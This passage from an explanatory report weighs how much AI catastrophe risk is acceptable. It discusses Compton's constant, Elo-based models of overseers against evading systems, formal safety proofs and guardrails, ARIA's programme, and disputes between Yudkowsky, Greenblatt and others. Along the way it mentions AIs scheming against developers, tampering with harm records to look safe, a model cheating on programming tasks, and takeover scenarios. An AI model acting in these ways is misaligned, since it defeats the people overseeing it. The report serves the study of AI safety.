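The risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculate how low this risk would have to be for the CERN collider to be acceptable, supposing that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that it was.

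For AI this term may be far larger. Few physicists thought a collider was likely to destroy the Earth even if the safety reports were wrong, but many AI researchers expect a substantial risk from superintelligence unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. If that risk were 10%, a safety case with a 1% chance of being flawed could not bring the total below 0.1%, however low its own estimate of the risk was. The same problem applies to a mathematical proof of safety if its assumptions might not fit the real system.

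Additional arguments lower the floor if they are independent. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would both be flawed only once in a million cases. But the two may share a mistaken assumption, which would make both flawed.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. With no plausible mechanism for disaster, refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. Atmospheric ignition did have a plausible mechanism. Bethe called it "simply impossible", but he was relying on an argument that, in 1945, had some chance of being wrong. A figure like Compton's would make sense as an estimate of that chance, though Buck's account does not suggest that Compton meant it that way.

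### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Tegmark and three of his students (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) define the "Compton constant", named after Compton, as the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. They do not claim to have measured it. Their calculation covers one plan for keeping control, in which a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still.

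The model treats each step as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to evade it. It borrows the Elo ratings that chess players use to predict results. If the system being overseen is rated d points above its overseer at this contest, the overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The overseer has a 50% chance of success when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance (one in eleven) when its rating is 400 points lower. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply.

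Adding steps narrows the gap at each one but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, but overseeing is enough easier than evading to give an overseer a 400-point advantage against a system of equal ability. A single step would then succeed half the time. With one intermediate system, the overseer would be 200 points ahead at each of two steps, with a 76% chance of winning each and about a 58% chance of winning both. A third step would reduce the overall chance to 56%. Without the overseer's advantage, the chance of success would be 9% with one step and about 6% with two.

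Engels and colleagues had existing models play four simple games and fitted lines showing how skill at overseeing and at evading oversight rose with general ability. They extended the lines to stronger systems and chose the best number of oversight steps. At a 400-point gap in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game, and less often against stronger systems. Even the 51.7% result means little, because an overseer choosing at random in that game would be right half the time.

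These estimates assume that the lines stay straight beyond the models tested and that failures at different steps are independent. There is also no particular reason to expect a gap of 400 points. The researchers instructed their models to deceive, so the results show how well a model evades oversight on request. They don't show whether a superintelligence would try to, which affects the risk just as much. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified, and propose treating the result as an estimate of the Compton constant only once someone has repeated the work in realistic settings.

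Tegmark has been less cautious, telling the Guardian that he had made calculations like Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The Guardian does not explain how he got this figure. The closest match in the paper is the failure rate at a 400-point gap, which is about 90% in two of the games and 86.5% in a third. If that is the source, his 90% is the failure rate of one oversight method in a toy setting, and other safeguards might prevent a catastrophe when that method failed.

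The formula from Ord and colleagues lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. If the model's estimate is 90%, but there is an even chance that the model does not apply to real superintelligence and the risk in that case is 10%, the combined risk is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. That is still enormous, but it depends on a guess about how likely the model is to apply.

The paper also allows for repetition. If people have to succeed at this kind of oversight again and again, with an interval τ between attempts and a failure probability p each time, the chance that they are still in control falls to one half after a time of

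τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

With p at 10%, this "control half-life" is between six and seven intervals.

### Belief or measurement

The physicists of 1942 could settle their question because they understood the forces between nuclei well. Nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence, so most estimates of its risk are expert opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, object that people give such figures the authority of validated estimates even though they are "not the result of a validated model or method". They add that a government must justify restricting people's freedom to them, and that a forecaster's percentage alone doesn't do this.

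Economists draw a related distinction between risk, where past cases show how often something happens, and uncertainty, where there are no such cases. Extinction by AI is a case of uncertainty. A percentage can still express how confident someone is, but it isn't as well grounded as a lottery's odds. In the discussion of *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong essay, the author contrasts AI with meteors. Astronomers agree on how an impact happens, so new data narrows their disagreement, whereas people who disagree about AI have different theories of what would cause the disaster.

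The spread of forecasts supports this. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that one group of forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while another gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. The events and dates differ, but hardly enough to explain an eightyfold gap. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes that such predictions are "not saying much about the world". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the usual way to test forecasters is to set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work when the forecast is that everyone will die. He sees some promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, since people would survive to check the results.

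Some critics want more scrutiny of the evidence before anyone acts on the numbers. An essay in Breakthrough Journal calls for examining the pathways and assumptions behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". Tegmark's 90%, as he has presented it, does not pass that test. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* treats the 1942 calculation as a model because the physicists investigated the danger before deciding. But before Trinity, they established that the explosion would not ignite the air. By that precedent, AI developers would have to show that their systems were safe before building them, even if critics had not proved them dangerous.

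In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities. He says that risk managers regularly work with contested figures drawn from expert judgement, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman it was nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' estimates were far more accurate, although they had no large sample of launches either.

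Price's point also extends to a threshold for acceptable risk. If someone values the benefit of going ahead at B and the loss from a catastrophe at L, going ahead makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is below B/L. A developer who refuses to discuss probabilities but builds the system anyway is acting as though the risk were below that threshold. But B/L is only a limit on acceptable risk, not evidence that the actual risk is lower.

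Price offers commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. This is thirty times stricter than Compton's limit. When limits are this low, even a very inaccurate estimate can be useful. If a 10% estimate were a thousand times too high, the true risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is still more than thirty times Compton's limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that nobody knows whether the error is that small.

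Showing that the risk is below such a limit is much harder. If the risk would be 10% without a sound safety argument, even an argument that calculated a risk of zero would need less than a 3 in 100,000 chance of being flawed to meet Compton's limit. Ord and colleagues doubted that the physicists at CERN could claim that much reliability, even though the physicists' argument rested on well-tested theories and direct observations of stars.

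## Plans that demand a proved bound on the risk

Some researchers want developers to prove that an AI system's risk lies below a stated limit before anyone uses it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a system's safety. OpenAI had testers examine ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They take civil engineering as their model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

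The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on this approach in 2024, with David Dalrymple as director. ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI systems. The agency hoped to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

### Where the limit enters

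Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as an AI plus three other parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check whether the AI meets the specification.

The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the AI's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) and the world model together, such as the probability of getting through a year without a serious accident. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in "some permissible set". In this example, if the set runs from 0.9999 to 1, the highest tolerated probability of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 a year.

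The definition leaves the permissible set open. Dalrymple and colleagues say only that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. A proof can therefore show that a system meets a limit, but people have to choose the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues do see a political advantage in the method, because developers would have to write down every assumption behind their claim, and regulators and the public could challenge those assumptions.

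"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also grades verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees. At level 9, the true probability of failure cannot exceed the bound the verifier gives, if the world model is right.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system adjusts the gates of a dam every hour, and a regulator allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that water will flow over the top. The world model gives probabilities for rainfall and river flow, and equations for how the gates change the water level.

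One way to prove the bound is to find a danger score that depends on the state of the dam. The score must never be negative, and must be at least 1 whenever water flows over the top. Suppose engineers can prove that from any safe state, with the AI in control, the expected score rises by no more than c in the next hour. If the score starts at s, then

P(overflow within n hours) ≤ s + n × c.

To see why, suppose the score is frozen once the dam overflows. Its expected value after n hours is at most s + n × c. The score is at least 1 whenever the dam has overflowed, so the probability of an overflow is at most that expected value. With s at 0.00001 and c at one in a billion, the bound for a year (8,760 hours) is about 0.000019, or 1 in 53,000, so the controller meets the regulator's limit.

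Finding such a score by hand may be hopeless for a complicated controller. Engineers can instead train a neural network to find one, then check the score with a much simpler program.

The proof assumes that the rainfall probabilities are right, that the sensors are accurate and that the gates move when the AI tells them to. It also covers only the harm in the specification, so a controller that protected the dam by flooding a village downstream would pass.

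Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a policy proved safe within it will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a million per hour, this comes to about 0.991 over a year. The proof therefore allows a failure probability of about 0.9%, roughly ninety times the regulator's limit. Many errors in the model would not cause a flood, but the engineers can't tell from the proof which ones. To meet the limit by proof alone, they would need a model that goes wrong less than about once in 100 million hours. The chance that an argument was flawed limited how low risk estimates for particle colliders could go in the same way.

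The proposed remedy is to watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simple backup system if any appear. Operators could also verify the controller for a limited period, then shut it down unless they can verify it again. Verifying it for one week at a time would make each proof easier, but each week's risk would have to stay below about 1/52 of the yearly limit.

### Bengio's bound for a single action

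The dam example relies on one model of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to limit risk when several models fit the data and nobody knows which is right. Following the majority of the models could mean ignoring a danger that only the correct one predicts. But if the highest risk estimate from any of the models is always used, and one of the models is correct, the true risk cannot be higher than that estimate.

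Some theories deserve less attention than others, so the method drops the least plausible. Each theory has a prior probability, before any data, and a posterior probability once the data are in. Rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories above it. Then, for any action,

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

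This holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability.

Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and imply risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 20% for some action. The weighted average risk is about 0.2%. The method drops the third theory and gives a bound of 0.1% if α is 0.05, but keeps it and gives a bound of 20% if α is 0.005.

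The bound depends heavily on α, and choosing α safely requires some idea of the true theory's prior probability. If that prior was one in a million and the developer wants 99% confidence, α must be below 1 in 100 million. With α that small, theories that almost nobody believes could block useful actions. The guarantee does not apply if the true theory was never among the candidates.

A developer would use the bound as a guardrail, rejecting any action whose bound exceeds a threshold C. Bengio and colleagues tried this in a simulation in which an agent chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain rewards. Any reward above a certain size set off an explosion that ended the episode. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but collected little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often set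 off an explosion.

Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths when C was 10%, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to about 93% over an episode. An AI system that took a million risky actions a year would need a C of about 1 in 100 million to keep its yearly risk to 1%. No existing method can estimate the risk of an AI's actions that precisely. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of estimation errors as an open problem, since an agent might learn to propose actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

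### Objections to proof as the standard

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for such a proof. The model can be crude if it allows for everything that might happen, but an AI system that talks to people could do harm by manipulating them, so the model must also cover how they might respond. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, a reader asked how a model could cover human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested specifying a wide range of possible behaviour for each person and verifying the system against all of it, which avoids having to predict what people will do. But if the range includes everything a clever system could talk someone into, very few useful systems would pass.

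They also reply that an AI able to carry out a complicated takeover would need an accurate picture of the world, which suggests that accurate models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because a verifier has to account for every escape route, while the AI needs to understand only one that works. They argue more convincingly that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions visible. That is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't make a bound calculated from a poor model reliable.

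Specifications can also miss harms. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest counting an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. They concede that applying this definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge", and someone would still have to choose the default.

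Bengio and colleagues note that one theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. An AI that tampered with the records could then look harmless. Their method offers some protection, because a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration. If tampering is harmful under the correct theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

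Defenders say that specifications need not cover everything people value, that AI could help draft them, and that other approaches to alignment also need some account of what the system should do. But a developer who trains a model on imperfect goals does not usually claim to have proved that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, a claim that requires a much more complete specification.

A third group of objections is about the gap between software and the physical world. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs to the hardware and building sensors that detect tampering. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

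The specification can itself contain probabilities, so the approach aims for a measurable risk, not perfect safety. Martinez Suñe makes this point online in reply to one of the critics who think the approach promises a failure rate of zero. The guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't. This answers a complaint in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that monitoring a system would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed.

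The objections are much weaker for narrow systems, such as the controller of a dam. Engineers know what the dam is for, can list most of the ways it might fail and can restrict what the controller does. They have none of these advantages with a superintelligence that advises governments or designs new technology.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has since given up its most ambitious aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

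Nora Ammann later replaced him as director, and he became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says the original project was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. She now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and has turned to making society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and put cybersecurity first. It is due to end in 2027.

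ARIA made this change because AI was advancing quickly and agreement looked unlikely, so it does not show that proofs of safety are impossible. But the programme no longer tries to make a proved bound the condition for releasing powerful AI. A formally verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, could protect a power grid from hackers who use AI, but it would not limit the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control.

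The revised plan still leaves the acceptable level of risk to the people affected. Ammann wants methods that would let them deliberate about risk levels, and bargaining formulas to combine their preferences when they disagree. One kind of specification she describes would cap the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This limits only marginal risk, so a system could meet the specification and still leave the total risk high if doing nothing is already dangerous.

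### A bound on training a dangerous predictor

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a nonprofit he helps to lead, with a design called Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. Separate code takes any actions and uses the predictor as a guardrail.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a risk that the earlier bound left open, that the predictor itself might be dangerous. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause harm above a set threshold even with the guardrail in place. The argument applies to harms that a predictor could cause only by making coordinated underestimates of danger across many questions. If a harm required 100 such errors, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance,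 the probability of all of them would be 1 in 10^100. But the errors would not be independent if the predictor had a hidden goal that produced all 100. The proof therefore relies on training that never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so does not push it towards such a goal.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to act. It also measures safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so it would miss a danger that the data do not reveal. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

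As in the earlier work, the threshold comes from outside the proof. Bengio and colleagues express it as a limit on the increase in the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer, which caps how much an answer may multiply the odds. If the threshold allowed the odds to double, an answer could raise a risk of 1 in a million to about 2 in a million, or a risk of 10% to about 18%.

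## Yudkowsky's fifty-percent bar and the plans that lower risk step by step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks for much less than proof of safety. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, he says he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This 50% limit is over 160,000 times the one Pearl Buck attributed to Compton.

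Yudkowsky adds the condition that the AI must be able to carry out a "pivotal act", a task big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Without this condition, even a harmless object such as a sponge would meet the bar. His usual example of a pivotal act is destroying every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He doesn't advocate doing this, and uses the example only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be.

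### Why a pessimist would accept 50%

Yudkowsky believes that existing techniques would leave the probability of everyone dying close to 100%, and that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting below that. He thinks anyone who got it down to 50% could probably get it below 5% "with only slightly more effort", so he has little reason to argue over whether the limit should be 50% or 5%.

On Yudkowsky's account, as safety work increases, the probability of catastrophe stays just below 100% for a long time, then drops sharply and levels out near zero. Years of good work before the drop would barely change the risk. Few projects would stop at 50%, because that point is in the middle of the drop.

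He thinks the flat part is so long because developers have to succeed on the "first critical try". They can learn from their mistakes with weak systems, but after a serious mistake with a system able to kill everyone, nobody would be left to try again. He expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But some problems may appear only in very capable systems, such as an AI deliberately looking more aligned than it is. If that problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the others will appear only after AIs have begun to hide their faults.

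A logistic curve is one way to make the picture precise. On such a curve, each unit of work divides the odds of catastrophe by the same amount, so the work needed to bring the risk from p down to q is proportional to

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)).

Going from 99.99% to 50% takes about 9.2 units, and going from 50% to 5% takes another 2.9, about a third as many. But *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book Yudkowsky later wrote, gives his estimate of the risk as more than 98%. Going from 98% to 50% takes 3.9 units, so going from 50% to 5% takes three-quarters as many, which is more than "slightly more effort". Yudkowsky's claim holds only if the starting risk is extremely close to 100% or the curve drops more sharply than a logistic one. A sharper drop would make sense if researchers are missing one piece of understanding and the rest is ordinary engineering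 once they have it.

### What Soares means by "safe"

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, used the same bar to define a "safe" AGI in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022). His definition deliberately doesn't require proof, since he doubts that anyone will be able to prove much about such systems. He also rejects the idea that safety means never taking a risk, and thinks it is very important that humanity eventually builds superintelligence.

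Soares compares the problem to designing a circuit that gives the right answer only some of the time. If a circuit is right 51% of the time, its designer can usually make it far more reliable. One standard method is to run it repeatedly and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority answer from about 6,800 runs will be right 95% of the time.

Soares claims that anyone who can build an AI that is powerful enough for a pivotal act and only 50% likely to kill a billion people has already solved most of the problem. He does not suggest that developers would get 6,800 attempts at superintelligence, and they would not. Whether his claim is right depends on where the 50% comes from. If engineers understand a method well enough to know that it fails half the time, and roughly why, they could probably improve it. If the 50% only reflects that they have no idea whether the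 method works, running it again would not help, and they would have no reason to think they were close to 5%. Soares seems to have the first case in mind, but most published estimates of AI risk are closer to the second.

A commenter on Soares's post described safety as "an ongoing process that prevents bad outcomes", with monitoring and other layers of protection, rather than a property of one system. This is the same disagreement as the one over the word "solved". Soares needs the AI to be safe enough only once, because a pivotal act would end the period of danger. Without such an act, people have to keep the risk low for as long as they build more capable systems.

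### The event and the alternative

The bar covers only deaths, so an AI that took permanent control of the world but killed fewer than a billion people would not violate it, although this report counts that outcome as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky also gives a looser standard: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". The difference between the two standards matters because some researchers expect survivors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks a successful takeover by misaligned AI would probably not kill everyone, but would very likely kill billions. His estimates below are of takeover, so they do not measure quite the same thing as Yudkowsky's bar.

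Accepting a 50% risk also makes sense only if the alternative is worse. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought it was, because if the leading developers all held back, weaker ones would build dangerous AI a few years later unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. A project with a 50% chance of killing people roughly halves their risk if they otherwise face a 99% chance of death, but multiplies it by ten if governments could instead enforce a halt that carried a 5% risk. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt, and if one is possible, the main reason for accepting a 50% risk disappears.

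### Partly aligned systems

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say no, but add that "partial alignment" is still likely to be catastrophic. They say that people who knew exactly what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error, but that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time today may still lead to disaster.

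Suppose a model behaves badly in 5% of situations. Humanity's chance of survival could be far higher than 95% if those situations are all minor tasks, but close to zero if they include the one in which the model could seize power. A developer who measures how often a model misbehaves has therefore not measured the probability of catastrophe, even if the model misbehaves less every year.

The two also say that their argument does not depend on AI improving suddenly. Their best guess is that machine intelligence has thresholds beyond which it becomes much more powerful. But even if progress is slow, they expect many important differences between the AIs that are weak enough to study safely and the first ones people could not stop.

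### The case that every effort helps

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity might survive largely through luck. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and had no surprising insights. He thought the outcome would remain uncertain whether safety efforts went very badly or as well as anyone could reasonably expect, so each improvement in research, security or regulation raises the odds of survival. He compared such measures to a bed net with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

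In his hopeful story, developers first build AIs of roughly human ability that turn out to be safe, because alignment at that level is easy or because fairly simple precautions work. Large numbers of those AIs then help align their successors, convince governments of the danger, or fix the security holes that a hostile AI would exploit. He drew heavily on conversations with other researchers, especially Paul Christiano, who led early work on training language models from human feedback.

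Karnofsky considered three common objections: that AI might pass human level too fast, that human-level ability might bring ambitious goals with it, and that a few misaligned AIs might defeat many aligned ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if each independently had a 40% chance of being right, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was. That would still fit his claim of a better than 10% chance of survival, but it would not be very reassuring.

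*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* develops the second stage. Its author thinks developers need only build an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a human expert about a year. They could then ask it to build a successor they can trust with two-year projects, and so on. Each generation has to align only a slightly more capable one, so partial alignment could lead to better alignment. The essay concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a takeover risk from 10% to 90%.

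Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied to this kind of plan in the book. They say an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass the best human minds, and that nobody should trust such an AI before solving alignment. The essay answers that many copies of an AI that can be trusted to do research for a year might be enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how capable the first useful AI researcher has to be. If it needs to be only slightly more capable than systems people have already tested, there is some reason to expect it to behave as those systems did.

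Commenters on the essay objected that it assumes the hardest part. One pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. People can check such tasks for cheating fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI makes it safer or helps it avoid supervision. The same commenter also challenged the range of 10% to 90%. The last digit of 139! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139) is certainly 0, because one of the numbers multiplied is 10, but someone who hasn't worked this out might think every digit equally likely. A wide range may likewise only mean that someone has missed the decisive argument. This is a fair warning, but it gives no reason to think that such an argument exists for AI.

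### Estimates with more and less effort

In an online exchange in late 2025, Greenblatt put numbers on how much effort matters. He asked whether a company that spends 5% of its resources on preventing AI takeover, and never slows down by more than that, could align AIs capable enough to do all its safety work.

He put the chance that such AIs would be scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers, at 40% by default. He guessed that the company's efforts would cut this to about 25%, or to 15% if it chose its research well. Even AIs that weren't scheming might do poor work on questions where nobody can check the answers. He put that risk at 60% if the company spent its safety budget as he expected companies to, and at 20% if it spent the budget well. The chance of failure in the first case is

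1 − 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.70.

The second case gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, somewhat above Greenblatt's stated 25%. He thought that if the company succeeded, there was about an 80% chance its AIs could keep later generations safe. Combined with his stated figures of 70% and 25%, this puts the total risk at about 76% with ordinary spending and 40% with good spending. He described the model as oversimplified and later called the 60% too pessimistic, but he didn't give a new figure.

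Greenblatt has also guessed that takeover risk might fall from 50% to 5% if developers did a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research very well once they had powerful AIs to study. Yudkowsky thinks that once developers reach 50%, getting to 5% takes only slightly more effort, while Greenblatt thinks that step might take most of the work. They also disagree about how hard it is to reach 50%. Greenblatt expects developers to be roughly there without the extra research, whereas Yudkowsky thinks getting there would be an extraordinary achievement.

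| Who | Estimate or limit | Conditional on | Is any level called acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Under 50% for over a billion deaths | An AI able to perform a pivotal act | Yes, under 50% |
| Soares | At most 50% for over a billion deaths | An AI able to end the period of acute danger | Counts as "safe" |
| Karnofsky | Over 10% chance of avoiding takeover | Almost no growth in the safety field and no surprising insights | No |
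| *Everyone will plausibly be fine* | 10% to 90% risk of takeover | The range the book's arguments allow | No |
| Greenblatt | About 70% risk of failing to align AIs that could take over safety work | 5% of resources on safety, spent as companies probably would | No |
| Greenblatt | About 25% risk of the same failure | The same resources, spent ideally | No |
| Greenblatt | Takeover risk falling from 50% to 5% | Very good work on a huge amount of ordinary research | No |
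| Greenblatt | 7% risk from misalignment | International coordination and heavy investment in safety | No |

Only the first two rows contain a limit, and a low estimate in the others does not mean its author would accept the risk. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, made this clear in 2023 after giving a talk on how AI companies might align their systems. He put the chance of takeover at 10–20% if companies followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He thought his talk had been far too relaxed about this risk, and said it seemed totally unacceptable for companies to impose it on the world unilaterally. His estimate is well below Yudkowsky's bar, but Yudkowsky was asking what would be better than near-certain death, not what risk a company may impose on everyone else.

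### How a cliff can look like a slope

A risk estimate can fall gradually even if the real risk does not. Suppose alignment requires some fixed but unknown amount of work, and anything less means certain disaster. A researcher who thinks the amount is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twenty years of work would estimate the risk at 50% after ten years and 5% after nineteen. The estimate falls by five percentage points a year, but the real risk stays at 100% until the required work is done, then drops to zero.

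Karnofsky's advice to pursue every improvement therefore holds even if risk drops suddenly at some threshold of work, provided nobody knows where that threshold is. He and Yudkowsky then mainly disagree about how much work is likely to be necessary. Yudkowsky is confident it is far more than people will do in time, while Karnofsky and Greenblatt think it might be modest.

The shape of the curve also depends on the plan. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises Google's approach for relying on eight conditions that must all hold. If the conditions were independent and each 50% likely, the plan would succeed 0.4% of the time. At 90% each, it would succeed 43% of the time, and at 99% each, 92%. Most of the benefit comes only when every condition is nearly certain, which produces something like Yudkowsky's curve without assuming a missing insight. A plan that needs only one of three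 independent approaches to work would succeed 49% of the time if each had a 20% chance, and 88% of the time if each had a 50% chance. Work on such a plan lowers risk much sooner, provided the approaches don't all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

The same split appeared when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2040* in July 2026, with Greenblatt as one of six authors. The report recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development and share safety research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt says the plan is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", which fits the view that the curve is gradual. Soares doubts that the plan would work as written, because people working with AIs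 on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He says that attempting it "doesn't look completely fatal", mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down instead.

### What evidence would distinguish the two

A useful test would be to apply the alignment methods that worked on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next. If the risk falls gradually, unpredicted failures should become fewer and milder. If Yudkowsky is right, new kinds of failure should keep appearing as models gain new abilities. Researchers could also check whether companies that spend more on safety have fewer serious failures. If they don't, developers may still be at a stage where spending more on safety does little to reduce the risk.

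*Everyone will plausibly be fine* cites some evidence of this kind for the gradual view. Researchers have trained models to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, and found that they also follow instructions about programming or in other languages. But the models had no chance to take over in any of these cases. Yudkowsky would expect much the same results, so they do little to show that he is wrong.

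Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing some alignment test if the gradual view is right, and an 80% chance if the steep view is right. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of the gradual view by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Ten independent passes would multiply them by only about 3.2, and a single failure would halve them. An unexplained failure in a weak model should therefore lower people's confidence in the gradual view much more than a pass raises it.

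Some of the most important evidence may also be hard to get. Much of the hopeful case would look stronger if AIs capable of year-long research turned out not to scheme, but a scheming AI would try to pass any test for scheming. Tests of weaker systems also don't cover the first system that could take over, which is where Yudkowsky and Soares expect the failure. This makes their view harder to refute in advance than the gradual one. That doesn't make their view false, but it is a reason to want independent arguments for it.

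### Why the shape decides what a threshold can do

If the risk falls gradually, the choice of threshold determines how long everyone waits and whether a lead of a few months over competitors is any use. Suppose the risk starts at 40% and halves with each extra year of work. A developer would meet a threshold of 20% after one year and 5% after three, but would need more than five years to reach 1% and nearly nine to reach 0.1%.

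On a cliff, the exact figure hardly affects the date. If one discovery takes the risk from 99% to 1%, a developer who makes it meets limits of 50%, 20% and 5% on the same day. The difficulty is knowing whether the discovery is real. A developer 90% sure that it is would have to estimate the risk at

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99% ≈ 11%.

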